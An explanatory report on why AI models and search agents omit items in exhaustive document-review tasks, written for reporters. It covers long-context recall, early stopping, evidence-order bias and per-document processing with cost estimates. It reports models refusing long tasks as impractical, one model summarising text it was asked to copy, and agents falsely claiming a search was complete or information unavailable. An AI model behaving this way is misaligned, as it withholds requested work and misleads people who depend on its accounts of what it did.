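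*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) explains the decline with the same arithmetic that made a complete list of ten items so unlikely at 70% recall. If a model misses each item with probability γ, independently of the others, the chance that it gets all N of them is

(1 − γ)^N.

Longer text raises γ, and each extra item multiplies the loss of accuracy. In this study, letting models reason before they answered raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points on average across 12 comparisons, but accuracy still fell when a long text contained many items.

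It is unclear how far the newest models have overcome this weakness. The main results in *Oolong* cover no models newer than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI's published long-context scores for Astra all come from MRCR. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 62% at 128,000 tokens, up from 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, gives some reason for optimism. But a high MRCR score is weak evidence that a model counts well. Bertsch and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 did very well on MRCR but much worse than the older GPT-5 on their own test.

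### Answers that come out too short

Part of GPT-5.2's poor score comes from refusals. With 256,000 tokens of input, it attempted only 32% of the questions and refused the rest as impossible or impractical. It got 53% of its attempts right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right. GPT-5.2 may have attempted mostly the easier questions, which would raise its accuracy.

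Other models reached their output limit before answering. A model can write far less than it can read. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, takes in up to a million tokens but writes at most 128,000, according to allthings.how. Reasoning can use up the output limit too. At 256,000 tokens of input, Gemini 2.5 Pro hit its limit while still reasoning on 64% of the questions and returned nothing, as did Gemini 3 Pro on 45%. DeepSeek-R1 tended to label every item before deciding which ones it needed, and more than half its attempts contained no answer. Increasing the reasoning effort doesn't reliably help. High effort improved GPT-5-nano's scores on short inputs but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens.

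A list that stops early is harder to notice than a refusal or a blank response because it looks finished. In another of Chroma's experiments, models had to copy a text that repeated one word up to 10,000 times and contained a single different word. This should be easy, but all of them got worse as the text grew. Some stopped too soon, and others kept repeating the word until they hit the output limit. They put the different word in the right place most often when it came near the beginning, so position still mattered for copying even though it no longer did for finding. Claude Opus 4 sometimes declined to copy the text and described it instead, much as a reporter who asks for 300 rows might get a paragraph about them.

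Developers also train models to be brief. OpenAI states that it trained Astra to include only the context that matters in its outputs. This is useful for a slide deck, but a reporter who wants every payment may need some that the model treats as unimportant and omits. OpenAI gives no figures on whether Astra leaves rows out of lists.

Summaries are meant to leave things out, and they tend to leave out whatever is rare. Suppose the chemical company's file holds 400 inspection reports, of which 397 found nothing wrong and three mention a cracked valve. "Inspections generally found the equipment in good order" is a fair summary of the 400 reports, but it is useless to anyone investigating the accident. Bertsch and colleagues mention that some earlier research judged summaries by whether they conveyed the consensus of the documents, a test this summary would pass. Researchers have done little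 to measure directly what summaries omit, and *Oolong* avoids the difficulty of measuring it by using questions with short answers.

The loss gets worse when a tool summarises its own summaries. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in long coding sessions, where its models have condensed earlier work whenever the context window filled up, and each round could lose the reason a fix had failed. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can now keep notes and search the earlier text instead. The feature was still experimental at launch, and OpenAI describes it only for coding, but it would be just as useful to a reporter using a model to question leaked documents over several days.

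### Will larger windows end omissions?

Context windows have grown from a few thousand tokens to a million or more. When a whole file fits in the window, no search has to choose passages for the model. The model can still omit material if it doesn't use all of the text or if its output is too short to hold the full answer.

Many sets of documents already fit in a model's context window. A few hundred contracts or ten years of a town council's minutes may come to less than a million tokens, and Meta advertised a window of ten million for Llama 4 in 2025. Big leaks are still far too large, and both leaks and context windows may keep growing.

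The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the model uses everything in the window. The MRCR scores support this claim for lookups. *Oolong* also offers some support for large windows. GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower on the *Critical Role* questions when it had to search the transcripts, in up to five steps, than when it received them whole, though the search tool was simple. But GPT-5 scored only 59% on a single episode even when given the whole transcript, and every model in the table above lost accuracy as the input grew. Until someone publishes list and count results for the newest models at full length, there is no good reason to assume that they use all of a long file.

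A model's output limit is usually large enough for the answer. At 40 tokens a row, 128,000 tokens would hold a table of 3,200 rows, more than most stories need. But the limit may be too small to also fit the reasoning that leads to the answer, as the blank replies from the Gemini models show.

Larger context windows reduce omissions because a file that fits in the window needs no retrieval step. For lookups in files of under a million tokens, they already come close to solving the problem. Finding every relevant passage in the same file is harder, because models' ability to do this has so far declined with length in every test described here. Larger windows also don't make unreadable scans readable.

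### Eighty payments under four spellings

Suppose a reporter has 400 bank statements and wants to find every payment to a man named Yusuf Haddad. Each statement lists 30 transactions and takes up 1,500 tokens, so the whole file is 600,000 tokens and fits in the model's context window. Of the 12,000 transactions, 80 are payments to Haddad, but the reporter doesn't know how many there are. The clerks who entered the payments typed his name in different ways.

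| Spelling on the statement | Payments |
|---|---|
| Yusuf Haddad | 44 |
| Youssef Hadad | 18 |
| Y. Haddad | 12 |
| Haddad Ysf | 6 |

His sister Yasmin also receives payments, some of them as "Y. Haddad".

A keyword search for the full name finds 44 payments, a recall of 55%. Searching for the surname alone also finds the payments under the last two spellings, but it includes Yasmin's payments and still misses all 18 under "Hadad". A language model should do better, because it can recognise that two spellings may refer to the same person.

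Suppose a model has to list 80 payments and recognises each with a probability of 99%, independently of the rest. On average it misses fewer than one, but the chance of a complete list is only 45%. For a 95% chance, it would have to miss no more than about one payment in 1,560. The log-counting result in *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* gives a rough idea of how realistic this is. If a model counts 53 events correctly 80% of the time, the same calculation gives an error rate of about 0.4% per event and a 71% chance of counting 80 correctly. Those logs came from a simulated environment and did not include complications such as one name spelled four ways.

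The misses may also come in groups. If the model treats Youssef Hadad as someone else early on, it will probably leave out all 18 of his payments. The reporter then gets a table of 62 genuine payments out of 80, a recall of 77.5%.

Letting the model match names more loosely can also produce wrong matches. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) describes this problem in measuring how complete a list is. Comparing names by their letters can miss that Richard Boleslavsky and Ryszard Bolesławski are the same film director, while comparing by meaning can pair the Nobel Prize in Literature with the Nobel Peace Prize. *LongRecall* uses both methods to propose matches and then has a model check each one. With the bank statements, loose matching would add Yasmin's payments to her brother's total, and a newspaper that printed that total would be accusing him of taking money he never received.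 The reporter should therefore ask for doubtful rows in a separate list, with the name exactly as it appears on the statement.

The finished table would take about 3,200 tokens, which any current model can produce. But to compare the names carefully, a model might first write out all 12,000 transactions. At 40 tokens each, that is 480,000 tokens, nearly four times an output limit of 128,000, so the model would have to take a shortcut or stop partway through.

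The reporter can make the job easier by splitting it into lookups in single documents, as *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* recommends. The model then handles one statement with 30 transactions at a time, and a program adds up the results. The reporter could also start with a list of every distinct payee name in the file, compiled the same way, and mark the ones that might be Haddad. A person can read several hundred names in an afternoon and would probably notice "Hadad".

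## Why a search stops at a plausible answer

When a program gives a model 400 bank statements one at a time, the work ends after the last statement. A search agent instead chooses its own searches and decides when it has found enough. It can get that decision wrong even if every scan is readable and it correctly interprets every passage it opens.

### The agent's loop

In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) divide an agent's run into turns. In every turn but the last, the agent reasons about what it needs, searches and reads the results. In the last turn, it reasons and then answers. After each search, the agent therefore has to choose whether to search again or answer.

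To score that choice, Shao and colleagues rate the evidence that each search returns. It gets one point if it is clear (C) and one point if it is sufficient to answer the query (Q):

E = C + Q.

The ideal agent answers when E is 2 and keeps searching when E is 0 or 1.

This rule works well for a lookup. If a reporter asks when the chemical company signed its lease, and the second search returns the signed, dated lease, the agent should stop. More searches would cost money and probably add nothing.

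Now suppose the reporter asks which managers received the inspection reports, and the true number is twelve.

| Search | New names | Names so far |
|---|---|---|
| "inspection report" | 5 | 5 |
| "inspection findings" | 2 | 7 |
| "inspection report" and "plant manager" | 0 | 7 |

The agent has found seven names, with a genuine email for each, and its latest search found nobody new. Its results would look the same if only seven managers had received the reports, but twelve did. The other five got theirs in emails with the subject line "Q3 paperwork", which none of the searches matched. Recall is 7 divided by 12, but the agent can't calculate that or tell whether its list is complete from the search results alone, because both depend on documents it hasn't retrieved.

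Experience with similar questions also doesn't show how many correct answers to expect, because the number varies widely. *KARL* (2026), a report by the software company Databricks on how it trained a search agent, includes a test with 1,000 find-all questions that have 14.7 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of 23. A list of seven could therefore be complete or only a small part of the answer.

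Agents can miss right answers and also add wrong ones. In the web-search test by Gupta and colleagues, the best agent found only some of the right answers for about 14% of the questions. For another 10%, it found all of them but also gave wrong ones.

Agents miss far more when the full answer runs to dozens of items. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven commercial research agents the topics of 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models, then checked how many of the papers in each survey's classification the agents found. Each classification contained 53 papers on average. The best agent, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9% of them, or about 11 papers, and the worst found 3.2%. In a re-test with three current agents, the best found only 25.1%, and the gain came mainly from listing more papers, which lowered precision. In 119 of the original 504 runs, the agent found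 the survey itself, whose bibliography contains the papers the agent was supposed to find.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a reporter. An expert's choice of papers is partly a matter of taste, and a topic alone is a much vaguer request than a question like "which managers received the reports". Low recall also doesn't show that the agents stopped too soon, since bad searches would also lower it.

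Early stopping has at least four likely causes: rewards for a single right answer, limits on steps and cost, poor judgement of whether there is enough evidence, and early evidence that commits an agent to one answer. The effect of rewards is still an inference. Researchers have demonstrated the other three, though mostly on questions with one answer.

### Rewards for a single right answer

Most tests of search agents ask for one answer because a program can grade it easily and objectively. Gupta and colleagues argue that this format encourages agents to look for a single item and neglects exhaustive research. Training could have the same effect. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward across many tasks. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, searching further after finding that answer adds no reward. An agent trained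 this way should learn to stop at the first good answer, and might do the same when asked to find every relevant item.

This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. Shao and colleagues compared a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with four search agents that other researchers had trained from it with reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each one answered without ever receiving evidence that was both clear and sufficient, and how often it had such evidence but didn't answer.

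| Agent | Answered without good evidence | Gave no answer despite good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B with examples in the prompt | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% |

All four trained agents answered prematurely less often than the original model. Search-R1 was the most cautious but still had the second-best overall score for correct answers. Rewarding right answers therefore seems to have helped these agents decide when to stop searching, at least on questions with a single answer.

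Databricks also got mixed results when it trained GLM 4.5 Air, an open model, with rewards for correct final results. The trained agent retrieved 37% more distinct documents over the same number of searches on BrowseComp-Plus, the test with a fixed collection of web documents. But it also gave up early more often than the original model. *KARL* suggests that the agent may have learned to associate short searches with right answers. Short searches do tend to succeed, because easy questions take less searching, but stopping early doesn't help with a hard question.

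A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one rewarded for single answers and the other for complete lists, and compare when each stops searching. Without such a test, the link between rewards and short lists remains an inference.

### Limits on steps and cost

Agents usually work under a limit on the number of steps, and a tight limit lowers accuracy. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compares people with agents using the same keyword search on 800 PDFs (18,619 pages) from DocumentCloud, a site where newsrooms publish source documents. People answered about 50% of the questions correctly with a single query, while Gemini 3 Pro answered about 12%. The model caught up after about nine steps, and both finished at 82.2%.

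An agent like this would do badly in a tool that searches only once per prompt, which is how OpenAI's guidance describes some of its models. Such a limit can also change which model is best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was ahead of Gemini 3 Pro when both had three steps or fewer, but Gemini was ahead at the end. A newsroom that picks a leaderboard's top model may use it under a much lower limit than the one in the test.

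Limits can't be the whole explanation, because agents also stop with steps to spare. In one example from *KARL*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped after 25 steps and concluded that the information was unavailable. Databricks's trained agent kept searching and gave the correct answer at step 155. (GLM 4.5 Air used all 200 steps that it was allowed and never found it.)

### Judging whether the evidence is enough

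An agent with steps left has to judge whether it needs them, and many agents judge badly. The table above covers 28,493 runs, in which GPT-4.1-mini rated the evidence. Shao and colleagues had first checked that its ratings largely agreed with those of human experts. The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they answered without supporting evidence, so stopping early rarely led to a correct answer.

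Researchers also quote a much higher figure from an appendix to the same paper, which is that the trained agents answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs. The main table gives 35.3% for the trained agents as a group, and Shao and colleagues don't explain the difference. The 35.3% figure is safer to use because it is clearly defined as the share of runs in which the agent answered without ever having received good evidence.

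Those agents were small and their questions were mostly trivia, but newer and much larger models have a similar problem with a realistic task. In *DOGBENCH*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents, including ones that run on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. For each task, an agent received a software change or a report of a gap in the software's documentation, and had to update the documentation if needed. This resembles a find-all question, because one change to a program can make several help pages wrong.

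The researchers read the logs of 1,267 submissions to find what led to each problem. In 30.1% of the submissions, the agent had found one reasonable page to edit and stopped looking for others. In 33.1%, it had stopped before it reached the decisive evidence and filled the gap with a plausible assumption. Some submissions count towards both figures. Only 6.1% contained fabricated content, such as commands that don't exist. Reading logs after the fact is weaker evidence than an experiment, and two authors have ties to a company that builds documentation agents. Even so, omissions and guesses seem to have been a much bigger problem than fabrication.

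A long run does not necessarily mean a thorough search, because an agent can stop investigating early and then put most of its effort into writing and revising. Liu and colleagues found no clear relationship between the length of a run and the cause of its failure. The agents also did not work harder on harder tasks. The rank correlation between difficulty and effort was about 0.03, where 0 means no relationship.

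How agents decide when to stop is less clear. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier paper, *CaRT* (2025), as evidence that models may rely on superficial cues, such as the number of turns so far, instead of checking whether they have found the decisive fact. That would explain why an agent stops at a similar point in an easy search and a hard one.

People seem to judge better when more effort is worthwhile. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* measures this by sorting the questions by the number of steps that each one took, then adding up how far the results depart from average accuracy:

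D(k) = (y₁ − ȳ) + (y₂ − ȳ) + … + (yₖ − ȳ).

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ȳ is the average over all questions. If an agent gets its quick answers right and its long searches wrong, D climbs and then falls a long way. The difference between D's highest and lowest points was 14.6 for people and between 22.9 and 73.2 for the agents. Agents were therefore more likely than people to spend their longest searches on questions they got wrong.

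People also changed strategy quickly when a search failed, while agents often only reworded their queries slightly. The agents that changed their queries most from one search to the next tended to be the most accurate. In the example of the managers above, another variation on "inspection report" would not have found "Q3 paperwork".

### Early evidence and early suspicions

What an agent sees first can influence what it looks for next and its final answer. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this on ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They generated 1,000 small fictional collections, each with 19 to 29 documents of around 18 words, which let them change one condition at a time while keeping the question and documents the same.

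One experiment changed only the order of the search results. The first page contained one document that supported the right answer, one that supported a wrong answer and one irrelevant document. Putting the wrong document above the right one made nine of the ten models more likely to give the wrong answer, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. Too many responses were missing to judge the tenth, Claude Fable 5. When the models received all the evidence at once instead of searching for it, the order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten.

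This experiment provides limited evidence about why agents stop searching because they had only three tool calls, enough for one search and two documents, and then had to answer. Each collection had conflicting documents, and several models reasonably declined to choose an answer in most runs. The order of the search results affected the models that did choose, although it is no reason to prefer one answer to another.

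Some models corrected themselves once they opened the right document. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 opened the right one in 58 runs and gave the wrong answer in none of them. In the 142 runs where it didn't open the right document, it gave the wrong answer 43% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always opened the right document but still gave the wrong answer in 69% of those runs.

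Xiao and Yu also gave agents a record of ten earlier steps that led nowhere, then measured how often they switched to a more productive line of search. Qwen3-Next switched in every run with no record, in 87% of runs with an equally long but neutral record, and in 23.5% of runs with the dead-end record. Seven other models also switched less often with the dead-end record than with the neutral one, but only by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points. A reporter whose agent has spent an hour on the wrong subsidiary may therefore do better to start a new session than to tell the agent to continue.

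In the experiment most relevant to reporters, Xiao and Yu added one sentence to the question, in which the user suggested a wrong answer, admitted to being unsure and asked the agent to check. The table shows how much accuracy fell and how much less often the searches returned any document supporting the right answer.

| Model | Fall in accuracy (points) | Fall in finding contrary evidence (points) |
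|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | No detectable fall | No detectable fall |

The two GPT-5.6 models went wrong during the search, often never retrieving the contrary evidence. This may be because the search tool matched keywords, so an agent that put the suggested name into its query would get documents containing that name. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax retrieved the contrary evidence about as often as before, but they were still more likely to answer wrongly.

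If a reporter writes "I think the directors learned about the valve in June, can you check?", the agent may search only June emails and miss a March memo showing they knew earlier. Asking when the directors learned of the valve, without mentioning the suspicion, is safer. Telling the agent to look for evidence against its leading answer is less reliable. That instruction raised accuracy by 23 points for Qwen3-Next and 30 for GLM-5 but lowered it by 10.5 for MiniMax, even though MiniMax opened more of the contrary evidence.

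These collections are tiny and artificial, and the documents in real files are longer and contradict each other less neatly. The experiments show that order, dead ends and suggestions can each change an answer, but the effects could be much larger or smaller in a real leak.

A model may also start a search with a hypothesis from its training. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a study by researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu. The study found that leading agents, on established tests, mostly used the web to confirm answers they already had, and did far worse when they needed information they hadn't already learned. An unpublished leak isn't in any model's training data, so scores on public web questions probably overstate how well an agent will search one.

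### Answering from a different source

An agent that can't find the right document may substitute a related one. It might summarise the 2018 inspection report when asked about the 2019 one, or rely on a press release about a board decision when asked what the board decided. The answer then addresses a slightly different question from the one asked, but it isn't a hallucination in the usual sense, because it cites a real source that supports it.

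Substitution appears to be common. In Stanford's 2026 audit of news chatbots, it made up 32.7% of errors, while failed retrieval made up 38.8%. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* has comparable results for the DocumentCloud files. Of 3,273 errors by agents, 35.7% involved the wrong document and 23% the right document but the wrong page, so in nearly 59% the agent answered without reaching the right page. Only 12.6% of these errors were refusals to answer.

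An agent can also estimate a figure it can't find. Gupta and colleagues asked which non-Mediterranean EU country transported the least freight in 2022, according to Eurostat. Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent identified the right candidates but couldn't find their totals, so it estimated them and got the ranking wrong. Its answer included the word "estimated", but a reporter who copied only the country's name would have lost that warning.

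Another of their questions was about the punctuality of US airports. GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that seemed to contain all the data, replied that it could not open Excel files, and stopped. The Gemini agent found the same data, tried other sources, and got part of the answer right. The Gemini agent's answer earns more credit on the test, but a reporter might prefer GPT-5 Pro's reply because it identifies the file, which anyone with Excel can open.

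To detect a substitution, a fact-checker has to compare the cited source with the one in the question and confirm that the year, author and kind of document match. Confirming only that the source supports the sentence will miss the substitution.

### Claims that a search is complete

Agents also make claims about their own work, such as "I reviewed all the board minutes" or "the file contains no earlier mention of the valve". Checking such a claim requires a log of the searches the agent ran and the documents it opened.

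Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to find a piece of information in 25 steps and concluded that it was unavailable in the collection, but another agent later found it. Liu and colleagues saw agents make a similar mistake with software documentation. An agent would search for an existing page about a feature, find nothing and conclude that the maintainers had left the feature undocumented on purpose, although the search result would have been just as empty if they had left it out by accident. Sometimes the missing page was the gap the agent was supposed to fill.

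The notes that agents write as they search are not a dependable record either. Shao and colleagues checked the notes in which agents assess what they know and what they still need. When the original model was given examples in its prompt, the retrieved evidence supported only 28% of its notes, and the trained agents' notes were supported even less often. The scoring is harsh, because it counts a note with a plan but no facts as unsupported. But some notes were plainly wrong. One agent retrieved a passage that named the comedian Jack Dee as the winner of a television show, then wrote that it still had to find out who won. It searched again and eventually gave the right answer.

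"Checked" is also ambiguous. In the test of result order, Claude Opus 5 did not open the right document in 142 of 200 runs, although the document was on the first page of results and the model could see a nine-word extract from it. If the model had then reported that it had checked the first page of results, that would have been true only if "checked" meant reading the extracts rather than opening the documents.

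When an agent reports that "there is no other mention", reporters should therefore check which searches it ran. If the log lists three variations on "inspection report", the agent has shown only that those three queries found nothing more.

### Searching too much

One reason not to simply make agents search for longer is that many of their searches are already wasted. In *KARL*, Databricks examined 87 questions for which GLM 4.5 Air and both versions of Databricks' own trained agent had retrieved every necessary document. The models ran most of their searches after they had found all of these documents. When GLM 4.5 Air got an answer wrong, it had run an average of 134 searches after that point. Two rounds of training cut the average number of searches from 91 to 32, while accuracy rose from 53% to 71%. For these questions, the agent needed to reason better about what it had found rather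 than search more.

Extra effort also brings diminishing returns. Gupta and colleagues let the Gemini agent attempt each question several times.

| Attempts per question | Fully correct | Gain per extra attempt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.2% | – |
| 2 | 74.5% | 7.3 |
| 4 | 81.7% | 3.6 |
| 8 | 85.7% | 1.0 |

If a question counts as solved in these figures when any one attempt was right, a reporter would benefit even less, because they wouldn't know which attempt to believe.

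A more expensive method may not help. In one of the set-ups in *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, models wrote programs to work through the DocumentCloud files instead of using the keyword search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed more than 270 million tokens this way, at a cost of $850, and answered 70.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.6% when it used the keyword search.

All this is a strong argument for stopping promptly on lookups, but a weaker one for find-all questions. Databricks could call the later searches wasteful because it knew that the agents already had every document they needed. Nobody knows that about a leak, where the ninetieth search might return nothing or find the five missing managers. Later searches can also find fewer documents without being less valuable, since a single late find, such as the March memo about the valve, would change the story.

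Having someone else search may be more useful than letting the same agent continue. On the DocumentCloud questions, people and Gemini 3 Pro had the same accuracy, but people solved 54 questions that the model missed, and the model solved 53 that people missed. Together they solved more than nine in ten. Pairs of models with similar accuracy agreed with each other much more, so a second model is likely to repeat more of the first one's mistakes than a person would. An editor with both sets of answers can concentrate on the questions where they differ.

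Even two independent searches can miss the same document, and neither shows how many relevant documents are left to find. Reviewers can estimate that number from a sample, or have the model process every document so that they don't have to decide when to stop searching.

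## Processing every document and keeping count

In per-document processing, an ordinary program goes through the documents from first to last and sends each one to the model separately with the same question. Because the program decides when to stop, an agent can't stop too early. The program also pools the answers and does the adding up, which models do badly. This loop implements the formula for a find-all question, Ans(q, C) = ⋃ Ans(q, c). The model receives every document, not just passages selected by a ranking, and most prompts are far shorter than the ones in which models began to lose items.

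### The procedure

Most of the work is bookkeeping around the model.

1. Inventory. The program lists every file and gives each one a unique identifier. It also computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, which is the same for exact copies and changes if anyone alters the file. It unpacks archives and gives every email attachment its own row. This fixes the total before the model receives anything.
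2. Text extraction. The program converts each file to text, with OCR for scans, and flags the failures. Software often reports no error for a file it couldn't read, so the flag should also depend on how much text came out. A 40-page PDF that yields 12 words has failed.
3. One call per document. The program sends the instructions and one document, and the model fills in a fixed form with the identifier, an answer of "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the sentence that supports it. The program can check that this sentence really occurs in the document. If a document is too long for one call, the program splits it into overlapping parts with their own identifiers.
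4. Retries. Some calls time out, and some replies are blank, incomplete or refusals. The program tries again, perhaps three times, and then records a failure. It must never record a missing reply as a "no". (The Veterans Affairs script came close to this mistake with the ceiling-lift contract.)
5. Reconciliation. The program checks that inventory = processed + failed + excluded.

For a file of 100,000 documents, the resulting ledger might look like this.

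| Status | Documents | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Processed | 97,400 | A complete form for each one |
| Failed | 1,900 | 1,200 with no readable text, 450 locked or corrupt, 250 with no valid reply after three attempts |
| Excluded | 700 | 520 exact copies, 180 system files |
| Inventory | 100,000 | |

Coverage is 97.4%. A program that processed one document twice and skipped another would still count 100,000, so it has to compare document identifiers as well as totals.

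The 1,900 failures are probably not a random sample. Scans fail more often than emails, and in an old company's records the scans may be the signed letters and handwritten notes. If 1% of the failures are relevant, the review has missed 19 relevant documents, and if 10% are, it has missed 190. One person could look through all 1,900 in about 32 hours, at a minute each.

Excluding exact copies can remove evidence. If the question is which managers received the inspection reports, a copy in a manager's mailbox helps answer it. The ledger should record every location of a document, even when the model receives the text only once.

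With this ledger, a reporter can also tell which claims of absence the review supports. An editor can check the statement "The model found no earlier mention of the valve in the 97,400 documents it processed." The statement "The file contains no earlier mention" goes beyond the review, because it also covers the 2,600 documents that failed or were excluded.

### What it costs

Model providers charge separately for input and output tokens. In autumn 2026, two mid-range models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, each cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's price list. At those rates, 100,000 documents of 3,000 tokens each cost $600 to process, and a 100-token reply for each document adds $100, for a total of $700.

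The $700 leaves out the instructions sent with every document and any reasoning the model does before it fills in the form. The last column of the table adds 1,000 tokens of instructions and 500 tokens of reasoning per document, with reasoning charged as output.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Documents and replies only | With instructions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $35 | $70 |
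| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $700 | $1,400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $1,400 | $2,800 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $3,500 | $7,000 |

Repeating 3% of the calls would add about $40 to the $1,400. Discounts can save much more than that. Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that don't need an immediate reply, which would bring the $1,400 back down to $700. It also charges much less for text it has recently processed and stored. With Sonnet 5.5, this could cut the cost of the repeated instructions from $200 to about $10 before the batch discount.

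The cheapest models cost a twentieth as much as the mid-range ones. Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for classification and extraction, which this method requires, but Anthropic sells the model and its recommendation is not a test result. A newsroom could run a cheap model and a mid-range one on a few hundred documents that a reporter has already judged and see whether the cheaper one misses more.

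Time is a minor obstacle. At five seconds per call, 100,000 calls would take almost six days if run one at a time, or about seven hours if run 20 at a time.

The price covers all the questions on the form, but a question the reporter thinks of later may require another pass. A reporter with 500 lookups would pay $350,000 to process the whole file separately for each one, while a search could answer most of them for a few cents or dollars each. Processing every document makes sense for the few questions that depend on the whole file.

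### Letting the model write the loop

In the procedure above, a person decides how to divide the file, but in *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) the model decides. The method stores the text in a programming environment and gives the model only a short description, such as the text's length and opening words. The model writes code that reads parts of the text, splits it and sends pieces to further model calls, known as sub-calls. The code stores the results and can assemble the final answer from them, so the answer can be longer than the model's output limit.

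They tested this with GPT-5 writing the code and the cheaper GPT-5-mini handling the sub-calls. The first test used 50 questions from *Oolong*, which involve counting and comparing items across a whole collection. The second, Oolong-Pairs, has 20 questions about pairs of items, and its score combines precision and recall. The third used 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus and gave the model 1,000 documents for each question, always including the relevant ones.

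| Method | Oolong, 131,000 tokens | Oolong-Pairs, 32,000 tokens | BrowseComp-Plus, 6 to 11 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the whole text in its prompt | 44.0 | 0.1 | 0 (too long) |
| Code but no sub-calls | 36.0 | 43.9 | 88.0 |
| Code and one level of sub-calls | 56.0 | 58.0 | 91.3 |
| Code and up to three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 | 92.0 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the text in a file | 52.0 | 4.8 | 94.0 |

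Sub-calls improved results on *Oolong*. Counting the questions about places in a collection requires judging each question, and code without sub-calls has to rely on keywords. The version without sub-calls did worse than putting the text in the prompt. On BrowseComp-Plus, where a few documents contain the answer, sub-calls added little, and an ordinary coding agent did slightly better than any recursive version.

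A recursive model may also skip much of the file. Zhang and colleagues estimate that having GPT-5-mini read all 6 to 11 million tokens would cost $1.50 to $2.75. Runs with one level of sub-calls cost $0.99 on average, and those with up to three levels cost $0.51, so the models almost certainly left a large part unread. In many runs, the model used prior knowledge to narrow down which parts to send to sub-calls. This is sensible when a question has one answer, but when the task is to find every relevant document, it can miss some, just as a ranked search can.

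Results also depend on how the model first divides the task. With Qwen3-Coder in place of GPT-5, one level of sub-calls raised the *Oolong* score from 36 to 48, but allowing a second level lowered it to 26. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to syntax errors in the model's code, which the extra level multiplied. The median run cost less than a plain GPT-5 call, but some runs went on so long that the average cost was higher. On a separate set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 50.6% when it chose how to split them and 65.6% when Zhang and colleagues gave it hints on how to do so.

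On the DocumentCloud files, the recursive approach processed more than 270 million tokens and was still less accurate than keyword search. According to *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, the whole collection contains 12.2 million tokens, so over the whole test the model processed the equivalent of the full collection 22 times.

A reporter can combine the two approaches by having a model write the loop once and checking the code before running it. Someone who can read a little Python will notice a line that discards every document without the word "valve". If the code also keeps the ledger, any part of the file the model skips will show up as a gap in the count.

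### Searching more closely

Two other designs still rely on search but try to improve it. One is an agent that searches the raw files with grep and other command-line tools. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* found that this agent was more accurate on BrowseComp-Plus than one with a conventional search engine. On 100 questions with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, the command-line agent answered 73% correctly, against 45% for the best conventional search, but it came across only 28.0% of the relevant documents on average, while the conventional search returned 56.7%.

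The two figures are compatible because each question has one answer and typically only one to four relevant documents. The command-line agent found at least one relevant document for 70% of the questions, nearly as often as the conventional search (74%), and made better use of what it found. That works well for looking up a single answer, but a reporter who needs to find every payment would do better with the conventional search, even though it scored lower.

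Direct search also works less well on larger collections. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, doubling the collection from 100,000 to 200,000 documents raised the number of commands per question from 38.5 to 86.9 and lowered accuracy by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and 20 of the 100 runs reached the command limit.

Keyword searches can return too many pages or miss evidence. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* searched 18,619 pages for single words from each question, and the median question matched about 4,000 pages, almost all of them useless. Three-word phrases reduced the median to about one page but found only 51% of the evidence. A search command's output can also be too long for the model. In most of the set-ups with GPT-5.4 nano, the software cut each result to 20,000 characters, so a count based on what the model received could fall far below the true number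 of matches.

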